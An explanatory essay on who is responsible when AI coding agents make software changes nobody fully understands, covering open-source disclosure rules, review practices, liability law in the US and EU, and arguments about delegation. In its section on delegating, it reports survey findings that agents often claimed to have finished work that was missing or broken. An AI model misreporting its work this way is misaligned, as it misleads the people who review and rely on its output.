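A gap in responsibility may not be a problem. Matthias describes a technician on Earth who loses a Mars vehicle in a hole because of a sandstorm and a 20-minute radio delay. Nobody is at fault, and society bears the loss. People accept this for many accidents, and a shop can still explain an error and refund its customers when nobody is to blame. The gap is more troubling if organisations can create it at will by arranging their work so that nobody is in a position to know. It is reasonable to blame a manager who could have arranged for someone to know and decided not to.

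### What open-source projects demand

Open-source projects let outsiders propose changes to their code, and have had to write down who is responsible for changes made by AI. *AI Coding Assistants*, part of the Linux kernel's documentation, bars AI agents from adding the "Signed-off-by" line that every contribution needs. The person submitting the change must review all the AI-generated code, sign off in their own name and take full responsibility. The signature mainly certifies that the contributor has the right to submit the code under the project's licence, so it would be valid even if the signer had misunderstood the change.

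Early in 2026 the kernel's developers also began asking contributors to mark AI help with an "Assisted-by" line naming the tool and the model's version. In July they shortened it to "LLM", for large language model. *[PATCH] coding-assistants* (Brauner, 2026) proposed the change, arguing that naming models gave their makers free advertising and added little or no useful information. However, recording the version would probably help an auditor find every change made by a faulty version of a model.

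In October the project's senior developers agreed to drop the line disclosing AI use. Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026) reports that only 1,884 of 18,533 changes in one development cycle, or about 10%, included it. One senior developer guessed that about 90% of contributors now used language models. Some had never read the rule, and others didn't disclose their use partly because they feared a backlash.

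Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, defended the decision, saying that contributors should understand what they submit, whatever tools they use. When Laurent Pinchart, another kernel developer, argued that the project still needed a way to set expectations about AI, Torvalds sarcastically told him to stop using compilers. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* notes that contributors would still take full responsibility for their submissions. Pinchart (2026) had pointed out in July that a separate kernel document still asks people to disclose when they have used tools to generate code.

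Torvalds's standard is sensible, but a reviewer cannot tell from a signature whether anyone has met it. During the July discussion, one developer, quoted by Brauner, suggested that the line should record how much a contributor had relied on a model, from translating a commit message to "everything and I have no clue what any in here does". If people answered honestly, that would be much more useful to a reviewer than "LLM".

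LLVM, a widely used set of tools for building compilers, puts more weight on contributors' understanding. Its policy lets them use AI but requires them to read and review everything it generates before asking anyone else to look. They should also be able to answer questions about the work. If someone submits the 2-second wait, a reviewer can test their understanding by asking what happens when the bank takes 20 seconds to reply. The contributor counts as the author and is fully accountable. LLVM also bars agents that act in the project's shared spaces without a person's approval.

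Since 2024, NetBSD, another operating system, has barred developers from committing code from a language model without written approval from the project's core team. The project presumes that such code is "tainted", meaning that its copyright status is in doubt. System76 has banned AI content from its desktop software COSMIC, according to the Russian news report *Линус Торвальдс отменил обязательную маркировку ИИ-кода в Linux* (2026). A ban spares volunteers from reviewing code that its submitter has not read, but it depends on contributors' honesty as much as the "Assisted-by" line did. It also does not ensure that anyone besides its author understands code written by hand.

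### Whoever merges a change owns it

Many companies assign ownership instead of asking for promises, because they can give orders to their staff. In 2006 Amazon's chief technology officer, Werner Vogels, described the company's rule as "You build it, you run it". Developers who had to respond to alarms would have a reason to write code that did not set them off. When an AI agent writes the code, a company has to base ownership on something a person does, and merging the change is an obvious choice.

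Oxide Computer, which makes servers, has published a rule that engineers are responsible for any language model code they use and must review it before asking a colleague to. Some programmers set themselves a stricter standard. *Generative AI and the Transformation of Software Development Practices* (Acharya, 2025) quotes Willison's rule for production code: "I won't commit any code I couldn't explain".

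*Owning Code in the Age of AI* suggests treating ownership as stewardship, in which an engineer owns a system by understanding how it behaves, monitoring it, responding when it breaks and improving it over time. This suits an operator better than assigning ownership to whoever merges a change, because the work continues after the merge. Under either rule, the owner needs enough time to do the job and the authority to reject changes. An engineer who owns 40 changes a month and can't refuse any of them is held responsible for errors they had little control over, which is what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

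### Reviews without blame

Many software companies investigate failures through blameless reviews. The people involved reconstruct what happened, what each of them knew at the time, and why their actions seemed reasonable. They then look for changes that would make the failure less likely. John Allspaw, who ran engineering operations at the online marketplace Etsy, argued in *Blameless PostMortems and a Just Culture* (2012) that engineers who expect punishment have a reason to leave out the details others need to prevent the next failure.

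Much of this idea comes from aviation. Elish cites the accident investigator Jerome Lederer, who objected in 1974 that "pilot error" does not explain why an accident occurred. He wanted categories that separated, for example, errors caused by an aircraft's design from those caused by ignorance or deliberate bad practice. In the payment case, "reviewer error" would explain just as little. A blameless review might find that the diff did not mention the bank, that the simulated bank replied too fast, and that the engineer had 20 other changes waiting.

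Blameless review can coexist with personal ownership if ownership means having to answer for a change and help repair it. The engineer can say "I approved this after four minutes, and I did not think about the bank" and then lead the work on a better test. The two conflict if her manager cuts her bonus over that statement, because the next engineer will say less. Companies still need a separate way to deal with people who act recklessly or lie about what they checked.

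In a blameless review, reviewers can also be too gentle with powerful people. If they conclude that "the process" left too little time for review, they may never mention that a particular manager set the pace and could change it. They can name that decision and assign someone with authority to change it without calling the manager a bad person.

### Four minutes a change

Suppose the shop's reviewer has four hours a day for code review. She used to receive 30 changes, which gave her eight minutes for each. Her manager then doubled the team's quota, so she now has four minutes for each of 60. About three of the 60 affect payments. The operator, here the head of the payments team, agreed that one approval was enough to deploy a payment change. A vendor's model writes a change that shortens the wait to 2 seconds, the reviewer approves it, and customers pay twice.

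The reviewer might have prevented this by spending a few more minutes on one change, but she did not know which one. In the laboratory, people who dealt with a silent defect spent an average of 10.8 minutes. At that rate, 60 changes would take her almost 11 hours a day. If the manager had let her spend 10.8 minutes on each of the three payment changes, they would have taken 32 minutes, leaving time for 52 others. The team would have merged 55 changes a day instead of 60, and she might still have missed the fault.

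| Person | What might have prevented or limited the harm | What it would have cost | Authority to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Reading every change as carefully as this one needed | Almost seven more hours of review a day | Could reject a change, but not the quota |
| Manager | Allowing more time for payment changes | About five fewer changes a day | Could lower the quota, unless someone above had set it |
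| Vendor | Training the model to ask before it shortens a wait | More interruptions for all its customers | Could withhold the model, but had no say over this deployment |
| Operator | Testing with the bank's real delay, and comparing payments with orders every night | Perhaps a few days' work | Could refuse to deploy payment changes on one quick approval |

On these facts, the manager and the operator deserve most of the blame, because both had the authority to reduce the risk and could have done so with little effort. They could have recognized the risk without knowing about the bank's 20-second delay. They only had to divide four hours by 60 to see that the reviewer would miss things, and to know that some of the changes handled customers' money. The operator would have to answer to those customers even if the manager were entirely to blame.

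The reviewer helped cause the harm and held a role meant to prevent it, but she had little real control. She would deserve more blame if she had told the operator that she checked payment changes thoroughly, or if she could have asked for more time without penalty and never did. If she had warned the manager in writing that four minutes was too short, she would deserve hardly any blame, and the manager could no longer claim not to have known.

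The vendor's responsibility is hard to judge without knowing what it knew. It could not have known about this bank, and every model makes some mistakes. But if its own tests had shown that the model often mishandled time limits and the vendor did not disclose this, it would have withheld information the operator needed to decide whether to accept the arrangement.

Blaming one of these people does not rule out blaming the others. If a director had threatened to dismiss the manager unless she doubled the quota, she would be in much the same position as the reviewer, and the director would have to explain why five more changes a day were worth the risk.

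## Who is liable in law

After the double charges, the shop has to refund its customers no matter who was to blame. Whether it can recover the money from the agent's vendor or anyone else depends on who is liable, meaning who has a legal duty to pay for harm or accept a penalty. A party may have to pay because of a contract, a negligence claim, a product liability claim or a regulator's penalty. Whether the defendant understood the change matters more for some of these than for others.

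| Route | What the claimant or regulator has to show | Does the defendant's understanding of the change matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | The defendant broke a promise, and this caused a loss | Usually not, unless the promise was to take care |
| Negligence | The defendant took less care than a reasonable person would, and this caused harm | Yes, but ignorance may itself be careless |
| Product liability | A defective product caused a kind of harm the law covers | No |
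| Penalty | The defendant broke a rule | Only if the rule requires someone to understand the system |

### Contracts and the vendors' terms

If a payment supplier promised the shop that it would charge each customer once, it broke that promise whether or not its staff understood the update. If it promised only to use reasonable skill, the shop would have to show that the supplier had not done so, and what the supplier's engineers knew would be important evidence.

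Vendors of coding agents promise much less. Anthropic's 2025 commercial terms made customers responsible for deciding, before they used output, whether it suited their purpose and whether a person should review it. OpenAI's terms of use for individuals required users to evaluate output for accuracy, with human review where appropriate. Neither company guaranteed that output would be free of errors. Both promised to defend paying business customers against claims that output infringed someone's intellectual property, but that promise did not cover losses such as a deleted database. For most losses it did not cover, their business terms capped what a customer could recover at about a year's fees.

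A customer who deploys a high-autonomy change has therefore usually accepted responsibility for a review that nobody carried out. This alone does not make the customer liable to others, but it makes a claim against the vendor much harder.

Contractual caps on liability do not always hold. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed millions of Windows computers, and Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights. CrowdStrike argued that its contract limited what Delta could claim. In May 2025, a Georgia judge let Delta try to prove gross negligence, which could allow it to recover more than the limit. Delta alleged that CrowdStrike would have found the fault if it had tested the update on a single computer. The dispute did not involve AI, and the judge decided only that the claim could continue. It is relevant to AI-made changes because the allegation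 concerns a missing test, and an operator can test code even if it has never read it.

### Negligence and California's AB 316

California's general rule, as the California Legislature's *AB 316* (2025) summarises it, makes people responsible for injuries they cause through "want of ordinary care or skill". A court deciding what ordinary care required may compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it would probably have prevented. Judge Learned Hand put this as a formula in 1947. Leaving out a precaution is careless if

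cost of the precaution < probability of harm × size of the harm

Suppose a test with the bank's real delay would have cost the shop $2,000, and the untested payment change had a 5% chance of causing $100,000 of harm. The expected harm was $5,000, so skipping the test was careless. Understanding too little to see any risk would not excuse the shop, because the court would ask what a reasonable operator would have estimated. An engineer who knew about the delay and approved the change anyway would be in an even worse position.

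Since 1 January 2026, California has barred the defence that the agent chose the 2-second wait by itself. The rule comes from the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), which the governor approved in October 2025, and is now section 1714.46 of the state's Civil Code. Under the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, no defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI may offer as a defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". This covers the vendor, a supplier and the shop.

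The law firm Baker Botts calls the ban narrow, and the rest of the section supports that reading. Defendants can still raise every other defence, including evidence about causation and foreseeability, and can show that someone else was partly at fault. The customer must still prove that the shop was careless. The shop could argue that no reasonable operator would have known about the bank's delay, or that the bank should have disclosed it.

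Much of the barred defence may return, because operators who can no longer simply blame the agent can still argue that nobody could have foreseen what it would do. That argument is weak if the operator let the agent change a payment system unsupervised, since some mistake was foreseeable even if this one was not. It is stronger if the operator had tested the change thoroughly. Unions supported the bill and the technology trade group TechNet opposed it, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316*, an analysis of an earlier version of the bill.

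A tribunal may hold a company liable for what its chatbot says without a special law, as a small Canadian case shows. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In February 2024, a British Columbia tribunal rejected this, found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation, and ordered it to pay about C$800.

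In 2025, the European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made fault easier to prove in AI cases (Micallef Grimaud, 2026, *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*). Negligence claims in the EU still depend on each country's law.

### Software as a product in the European Union

Under product liability, a claimant does not have to show that anyone was careless. The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces rules from 1985 and expressly makes software a product, whether a customer installs it or uses it over the internet. The directive treats software developers, including providers of AI systems, as manufacturers. Source code by itself does not count as a product, and the directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity. A company that builds such software into a commercial product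 is liable for the software's defects.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. A warning does not make an unsafe product safe, so a vendor cannot avoid liability to an injured person by telling users to check everything. The directive's preamble adds that a manufacturer remains liable for harm from a product it designed with "the ability to develop unexpected behaviour". Under this rule, the maker of Matthias's lift could not have avoided liability by arguing that it did not expect the lift to learn to leave an executive waiting.

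The rules on updates matter most for AI-made changes. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after it first sold the product. It loses this defence if the defect came from a software update within its control, including one it authorised someone else to supply. The manufacturer can therefore be as liable for an AI agent's update in the product's third year as for the first release. If another company substantially modifies the product and puts it back into use, that company becomes liable as a manufacturer. A modification is substantial if it meets the threshold in safety rules. If those rules set no threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original risk assessment did not foresee, and also changes or increases the danger.

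A manufacturer has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect, judged by the most advanced knowledge accessible anywhere rather than by what the company knew. If a competent tester could have found the fault, the defence fails even if nobody at the company had read the code. Some countries are stricter, and Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Finland will continue to exclude this defence altogether.

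Understanding the system matters again in court, because the claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. But a court can order the company to disclose evidence once the claim looks plausible. The court presumes that the product was defective if the company does not comply, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it malfunctioned in an obvious way. If a case is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely, without explaining how the AI system works inside.

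The company may rebut these presumptions, but that is hard if nobody there can explain the change and the logs are missing. A court can also require the company to present its evidence in an easily understood form. The company may then have to pay experts to work out, under a deadline, what its agent did a year earlier.

The directive covers software, but only some kinds of harm. Only natural persons can claim, and only for death or injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used solely for work, and loss of data. The directive excludes data with any professional use, although Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) describes the data covered more broadly, as data "not used exclusively for professional purposes". The directive also excludes purely financial loss, so the shop's customers could not use it to recover a double charge.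 Where the directive applies, no contract can reduce what the injured person receives.

In the United States, the law varies by state, and courts have long disagreed about whether software is a product. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed against Character Technologies, the maker of a chatbot app, where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas in its output. Britain may follow the EU in treating software as a product. The Law Commission proposed this in October 2026 and expects to report in late 2027, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026).

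### When the directive applies

The consolidated version of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original text said after 9 December, which would have left out products first sold on that day, so a correction in May 2026 changed the date. Older products stay under the 1985 rules, and Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) predicts that the two regimes will run side by side for about ten years. A substantial modification brings an older program under the new rules, but a small fix does not.

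Member states had until 9 December to write the directive into national law, and many were slow. Reed Smith found in August that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, twelve countries had drafts, seven had taken first steps and five had made no known progress. An Eversheds Sutherland article dated 3 November listed only Hungary and Croatia as finished, perhaps because Lithuania's act had passed but was not yet in force. Germany published its act on 27 October, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). Ireland's government had said it would meet the deadline but had not published a draft by 4 December, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

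A directive does not by itself give one private party a claim against another. An injured person in a country that misses the deadline therefore has to rely on existing national law, which judges must interpret in line with the directive as far as they can.

### Penalties and the duty of human oversight

A regulator can impose a penalty even if nobody suffered a loss. The EU's AI Act comes closest to making a person's understanding a legal duty. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate, the overseer must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, and interpret its output correctly. The overseer must also be able to disregard or reverse that output, stop the system, and stay alert to the tendency to trust it too much.

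Article 26 applies to deployers, the organisations that use such systems. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The reviewer with four minutes for each change would probably lack the support, and could not have refused the quota. Deployers must also monitor the system, and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk. A large company that breaches these duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

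Both articles cover only high-risk systems. The duties begin on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other safety laws regulate, such as medical devices. Like the Act's logging duties, they apply to the high-risk system, not to a coding agent that edits it. Someone who oversees a hiring system therefore has to understand how it behaves, but not every line of code an agent wrote.

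American bank regulators have dealt with a similar problem, because banks use models from vendors who keep their workings secret. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency told banks to validate these models even if they could not inspect the code. Those banks were to rely more on changing the inputs to see how the results moved, and on comparing the results with those of other models. They were also to ask the vendor for its test evidence, keep as much knowledge as possible within the bank, and plan for the model becoming unavailable. The guidance concerned models that produce estimates, such as the chance that a borrower defaults, rather than agents that edit software. But a payments team could test an agent's code in the same way, by varying the bank delays.

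### Approving a class of changes in advance

Makers of medical devices in the United States often need permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before they significantly change a device. Since December 2022, the law has also let the FDA approve a plan for future changes, called a predetermined change control plan. The maker submits the plan with the device and can later make the changes it describes without a new application.

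The FDA's guidance for AI-enabled devices divides the plan into three parts. The first describes each permitted change in enough detail to test it. The second sets out how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update, and what results the update must achieve. The third weighs the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes combined.

The plan for a hypothetical program that looks for bleeding on brain scans might let the maker retrain the program on images from two new types of scanner. The maker could release the new version under the plan only if it found at least 95% of the bleeds in 1,000 scans kept out of its training, raised no more false alarms than the old version, and did equally well for older and younger patients. A version that also looked for tumours would need a new application, however well it performed.

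The FDA's reviewers can approve such changes without seeing the later versions because they have already examined the limits and tests. The maker must still follow the plan and record what it did. A shop could write a similar plan for its payment service that lets an agent choose any wait between 25 and 60 seconds, if a simulation with the bank's real delay produces no double charges. The 2-second wait would fall outside the plan and go to a person for review. "Speed up checkout" would not qualify as a plan because it states a goal without specifying which changes are permitted.

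Under the AI Act, changes to a high-risk system that keeps learning do not require another official assessment if the provider described them in the first one.

### What insurers will cover

Insurance can pay for some of these losses, but policies differ on AI. Verisk, a company that drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. An operator could find at renewal that its policy no longer covers an agent's mistakes. Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI. In 2025, the Canadian company Armilla began offering a policy, backed by underwriters at Lloyd's of London, for losses from AI tools that perform worse than expected.

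None of the disputes involving Delta, Air Canada and Character Technologies concerned an agent that altered a running system, so they give insurers little help in pricing that risk. Before covering AI-made changes, an insurer may ask how a company reviews them. If the company answers that an engineer reads every change, but its records show approvals after a few seconds, the insurer may have grounds to refuse a claim.

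### A clinic's lost appointments

Suppose that in January 2027 a German company first releases an appointment program for clinics, which it runs for them over the internet. In March it asks a coding agent to remove duplicate bookings. The agent treats repeat visits to the same doctor as duplicates, and the company's engineer approves the update after four minutes. Overnight the update deletes 2,600 future appointments at one clinic, and the clinic's own backup is empty. A patient who takes a blood thinner is not called for a test and suffers a bleed that the test would probably have prevented.

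The patient loses €90,000, and the clinic loses €30,000 in empty appointments and overtime. The clinic's contract with the software company limits the company's liability to a year's fees, which come to €5,000. The agent's vendor limits its liability to the software company in the same way, to the €8,000 the company paid it over the previous year.

The patient's best claim is against the software company. The directive covers her kind of injury, the update was within the company's control, and the €5,000 limit does not bind her. She has to show that the program was unsafe and that this caused the bleed, but the disclosure rules and presumptions may help. The company cannot reduce what it owes her by pointing to the clinic's empty backup. She might also sue the clinic for failing to take reasonable care. Nobody would expect the clinic to have understood the update, but it could have tested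 the backup or kept a separate list of patients who needed urgent tests.

Her claim against the model's vendor is much less certain. The agent helped make the appointment program but is not part of it, so she would probably have to show that the agent was itself a defective product and that its defect caused her injury. If the agent had run inside the program and tidied the bookings there, the vendor could be liable for a defective component, alongside the software company. A&O Shearman notes that German courts can now order third parties to disclose evidence, so she might obtain the vendor's logs without suing it. But if the vendor refused, the court would not presume that the program was defective.

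The clinic cannot use the directive, because it is a company and the lost data were professional. It has a contract claim for €30,000, but the limit cuts this to €5,000 unless the clinic can show something like gross negligence. German courts generally do not let standard terms limit liability for such conduct. The software company can then try to recover from the vendor, but the vendor's terms made the software company responsible for reviewing the output. Even if the software company succeeds, it may get no more than €8,000.

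| Who bears the €120,000 | If the limits hold | If the software company was grossly negligent |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | €0 | €0 |
| Clinic | €25,000 | €0 |
| Software company | €87,000 | €112,000 |
| Model vendor | €8,000 | €8,000 |

The table assumes that the patient recovers everything from the software company, which then recovers the full €8,000 from the vendor. If the vendor owes nothing, the software company bears the €8,000 too.

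A regulator might also impose a fine. Under EU data protection law, the accidental destruction of personal data can be a breach that the clinic must report within 72 hours, and both the clinic and the software company had a duty to keep the records secure. The AI Act's oversight duties would probably not apply, since ordinary appointment software is not high-risk. An American software company would not need a change control plan, because Congress has excluded software that manages appointment schedules from the definition of a medical device.

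If the patient lived in California and sued for negligence, the software company could not use the agent's autonomy as a defense, but it could argue that the deletion was unforeseeable or that the clinic was partly at fault. She would have to prove carelessness, and her best evidence might be the engineer's four-minute approval, which makes no difference to her product liability claim in Germany.

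## The arguments for and against delegating changes nobody fully understands

A court could order the appointment company to pay the injured patient without deciding whether anyone should approve an update they do not understand. Some writers think nobody ever should, while others think requiring understanding would do more harm than it prevented. Many people accept parts of both arguments, so it helps to examine each premise separately.

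### The argument for requiring understanding

1. Whoever is accountable for a system must be able to answer for it.
2. Answering for it means being able to explain it, verify changes to it and repair it.
3. Nobody can do this without understanding each consequential change.
4. So nobody may approve a change they do not understand.

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield come close to this conclusion in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, where they call approving AI-written work without understanding it "meaningless".

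Few people deny that an accountable person must be able to answer for the system. Expecting to answer for it also seems to make people more careful. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked them more and deferred less to automation.

It is less obvious that this person must be able to explain, verify and repair the work herself. A hospital director answers for surgery she could not perform. If a patient dies, she can say who operated, show that the surgeon was qualified, and report how often such patients die at her hospital. She cannot say whether the surgeon should have clamped an artery sooner, and nobody expects her to, but it is her job to make sure that somebody in the hospital can.

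The audits that Bodkin and colleagues propose for AI companies allow for this division of knowledge. An independent auditor picks a piece of work, which may include hundreds of commits, and questions the team responsible for it, much as examiners question a doctoral student. The team may use AI to find and display its work but not to produce answers. Someone on the team must be able to answer each question about the design, the code's behaviour and the process, but no one person has to answer them all. The team doesn't have to explain why a trained model behaves as it does, because the whole industry understands that poorly. If the team fails, the company pauses every release that depends on the work until the team has filled the gap in its knowledge. The auditors examine only a sample, but if a quarter of the company's work would fail, 17 random audits would have a 99% chance of finding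 at least one failure.

People depend on one another's knowledge all the time. In *Epistemic dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig listed things he believed without having the evidence, including that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car kept stalling because its carburettor needed rebuilding. He argued that either a person can know such things by trusting others, or only a community can know them.

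But in Hardwig's examples somebody has the evidence. A mechanic has looked at the carburettor, and the director's question about the patient will eventually reach a surgeon. If the shop's owner asks why the payment service waits 2 seconds, the question may pass from manager to reviewer without reaching anyone who knows.

A defender of delegation can reply that good enough evidence of reliability makes this kind of insight unnecessary. Durán and Formanek (2018) argue in *Grounds for trust* that people may trust the results of a computer simulation if the process that produces them is reliable. They draw evidence of reliability from tests of the simulation, the robustness of its results, its past successes and failures, and expert knowledge. *Beyond transparency* (2025) applies the same idea to algorithms, using evidence from outside the algorithm.

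Medicine has long relied on evidence of this kind. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and researchers still cannot explain why lithium stabilises mood. *Black-box assisted medical decisions* credits these examples to the philosopher Alex John London and treats them as the best objection to its own case against straightforward reliance on opaque medical AI.

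There are two good replies to London. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* reports the argument that a drug's effect in a trial often carries over to ordinary practice, while a machine-learning model can perform much worse even at another hospital in the same city. *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* points out that only specialists may operate an X-ray machine, because it can fail in ways that someone has to control.

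A coding agent is more like the X-ray machine than the drug, because it writes something new each time, whereas every lithium tablet contains the same substance. If an agent has correctly renamed 5,000 functions, that is some reason to trust it with the next renaming, but hardly any reason to trust it to write a new rule about refunds.

The strict conclusion is therefore too demanding on the person who approves a change. The premises support a weaker rule, that someone may approve a change only if they can reach people who know what it is for, can tell whether it has gone wrong and can fix it. For some changes, those people can do this without reading the code, but the change to the retry wait required someone who knew about the bank's delay.

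### The argument for delegating

1. Agents make some changes as well as people do, or better.
2. People cannot review changes as fast as agents produce them.
3. Waiting for a person has its own cost.
4. Operators never fully understood their older systems either.
5. So operators should let agents make some changes that nobody fully understands.

The translation of Bun showed that agents do some work very well. The evidence on everyday changes is more mixed. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 41% of developers said agents often claimed to have finished when parts were missing or broken, and 65% had noticed code becoming more complex, bloated or hard to maintain. Even Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, said in September that production code written by Claude "should have a higher bar" than human code. Willison quotes his list of the tests, daily fuzzing and automated reviews that Anthropic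 uses to enforce that standard.

People cannot keep up with the present volume of changes. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found that most AI-generated pull requests in a GitHub dataset received no review, and that AI agents dominated the reviews that took place. Using AI as a reviewer may not solve the problem. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) compared developers' use of AI review with their difficulty in keeping up, and the results did not support the idea that AI review removes that difficulty. But overloaded teams may be the most likely to adopt AI review, so the comparison cannot show that it fails to help.

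But somebody chose that volume of changes, which at the company He and colleagues studied followed from an output target that managers could have set lower. A backlog of unread changes might be a reason to make fewer changes. Anyone who uses it to justify approving changes unread also has to show that waiting would be worse.

Waiting until someone understands a change can sometimes do serious harm. In March 2017, the developers of Apache Struts, a toolkit for building web applications, released a fix for a serious flaw. The credit agency Equifax left one of its systems unpatched, and in May attackers used the flaw to get in. They took data on about 147 million people, and Equifax later agreed to a settlement of at least $575 million. A team that spent those two months making sure it understood the fix would have been just as exposed. Most changes are far less urgent, though. A shop that waits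 a week for a faster checkout only goes without the improvement for that week.

Operators had gaps in their understanding before they used AI, but this does not make larger gaps safe. An old system has usually been in use for years, and somebody has repaired it often enough to know where it tends to fail. Agents may also help least with old systems. He et al. estimate that adopting AI raised a developer's output by 44% in repositories created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, an increase too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The newer repositories also used more modern technology, so age may not explain the difference.

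Even where all these premises hold, something other than human understanding has to catch the agent's mistakes. Tests and AI reviewers that share the agent's blind spots add little. *Owning Code in the Age of AI* contrasts AI-written code with ordinary software libraries, which programmers have long used without reading. A library came with a contract, so its users knew what it did, what it did not do and roughly where it would fail. With AI-written code, nobody can be sure what assumptions are built in. A strong independent check on whether the output is correct can make up for the missing contract, but teams building something new seldom have one.

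Delegation can also weaken the competence it depends on, as Bainbridge warned of automated plants. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." He also said that researchers were losing the ability and the will to take true ownership of research driven by models.

### Litt and Haldar on what people need to know

Both arguments treat understanding mainly as a way to catch errors. In *Understanding is the new bottleneck*, Litt (2026), a design engineer at the software company Notion, thinks people should "understand to participate", because a project takes many rounds of work with an agent and what people know about the system helps them come up with the next idea. He welcomes agents' improving ability to verify their own work, but thinks catching errors is slightly the wrong reason to want understanding.

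In the payment service, for example, someone who knew why the wait was 30 seconds might suggest telling customers immediately that their order is being processed and confirming payment later. Checkout would feel faster without extra charges. Someone who knew only that the tests had passed would have to rely on the agent to think of this.

Litt uses AI to understand changes faster. His explanations of a change start with the background and purpose, go through the code in a sensible order, and end with five questions. He won't send code to anyone until he can answer them. When he moved his website to a new framework, he could only say that Claude's script looked "about right". So he had Claude build a control panel that let him carry out the move step by step, with the old and new sites side by side. He felt this taught him about as much as making the move by hand, in much less time.

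The quiz is a sensible precaution, since people can easily mistake reading something for understanding it. But if the agent also writes the questions, they may cover only what the agent found. Litt could answer five questions about the retry code and still not know about the bank's 20 seconds. He also reports his own experience rather than a trial, and he acknowledges his bias towards Notion, which he recommends for sharing the explanations.

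Vivek Haldar, who has worked as an engineer and an engineering manager, responded to Litt in *Cognitive Debt and the Future of Programming*, objecting that the word "debt" makes a lack of understanding sound like a failure. Families take out mortgages and businesses borrow to grow, and people in finance call this leverage because it can multiply both gains and losses. A startup may be right to accept messy code in order to find customers before its money runs out. Haldar thinks what matters is the kind of leverage a team is taking on and whether it understands the risk.

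He also argues that programming has always advanced through abstraction, which he calls "a license to forget". Nobody who writes an app keeps the compiler, the processor and the physics of its circuits in mind. In his view, people need to understand "the right layer, at the right time, with the right fidelity" for the decision they face. In the payment service, the right layer might be the facts about the bank and the rule that each customer pays once, rather than the code that sends the retry.

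Haldar thinks people can already ignore agent-written code for some kinds of app, where they could keep the specification and regenerate the code, but that in most cases they still have to supervise. He dislikes this arrangement for Bainbridge's reasons, and describes it as "enough automation to create distance, not enough automation to create trust".

Litt and Haldar are closer than they first appear. Litt does not ask anyone to understand everything, and Haldar says that losing the theory of a system is dangerous. They differ in what they emphasize while agents are good but not dependable. Litt uses his quiz to slow the work to a speed people can follow, while Haldar stresses that programmers have repeatedly moved up a level and left the details to their tools.

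Haldar's comparison with borrowing leaves out the lender. A bank checks a family's income before it offers a mortgage, but nobody outside has to approve a software team's decision to leave another 50,000 lines unread. The people who take the risk also may not be the ones who lose. If a founder's app has a dozen users, the founder has the most to lose from unread code, but in a payment service, customers could lose money too.

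### Zechner's case for slowing down

Zechner (2026), in *Thoughts on slowing the fuck down*, worries more about thousands of small errors building up than about any single unread change. He works on the technology himself; Willison notes that he created Pi, the framework used by the agent OpenClaw.

Zechner argues that a human programmer can add only so many mistakes in a day, and usually fixes them once they become painful enough. A group of agents can add far more, and will repeat a mistake until somebody notices it and changes their instructions. Each agent also sees only part of the program, so it may duplicate existing code. As the program grows, the agents find a smaller share of what they need to know, so they have more trouble cleaning it up. Zechner thinks two people with agents can make a program as tangled in weeks as a large company would in years.

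Zechner recommends generating no more code each day than the team can review, and writing the parts that define the system's design by hand. A reviewer who reads 400 lines an hour for four hours a day could review 1,600 lines daily. At that rate, the 20,000 lines that Zechner says no human could write in a few hours would take twelve and a half days to review. He is happy to delegate work that does not require understanding the whole system, that the agent can evaluate itself, or that nobody's life or income depends on, provided a person makes the final check.

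Zechner admits that his evidence of declining quality is anecdotal. The flat revert rate found by He and colleagues is evidence against a sudden collapse, but much weaker evidence against a gradual build-up of problems. Willison agrees with Zechner that agents' mistakes accumulate faster, but isn't convinced that writing code by hand is the best answer. A manager can apply a daily limit without knowing which changes are faulty. The limit's main drawback is that it treats all code alike. Willison points out that a team can safely know little about code that just fetches data and passes it on, but cannot plan confidently around core code it does not understand.

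### Estimating the loss from a change

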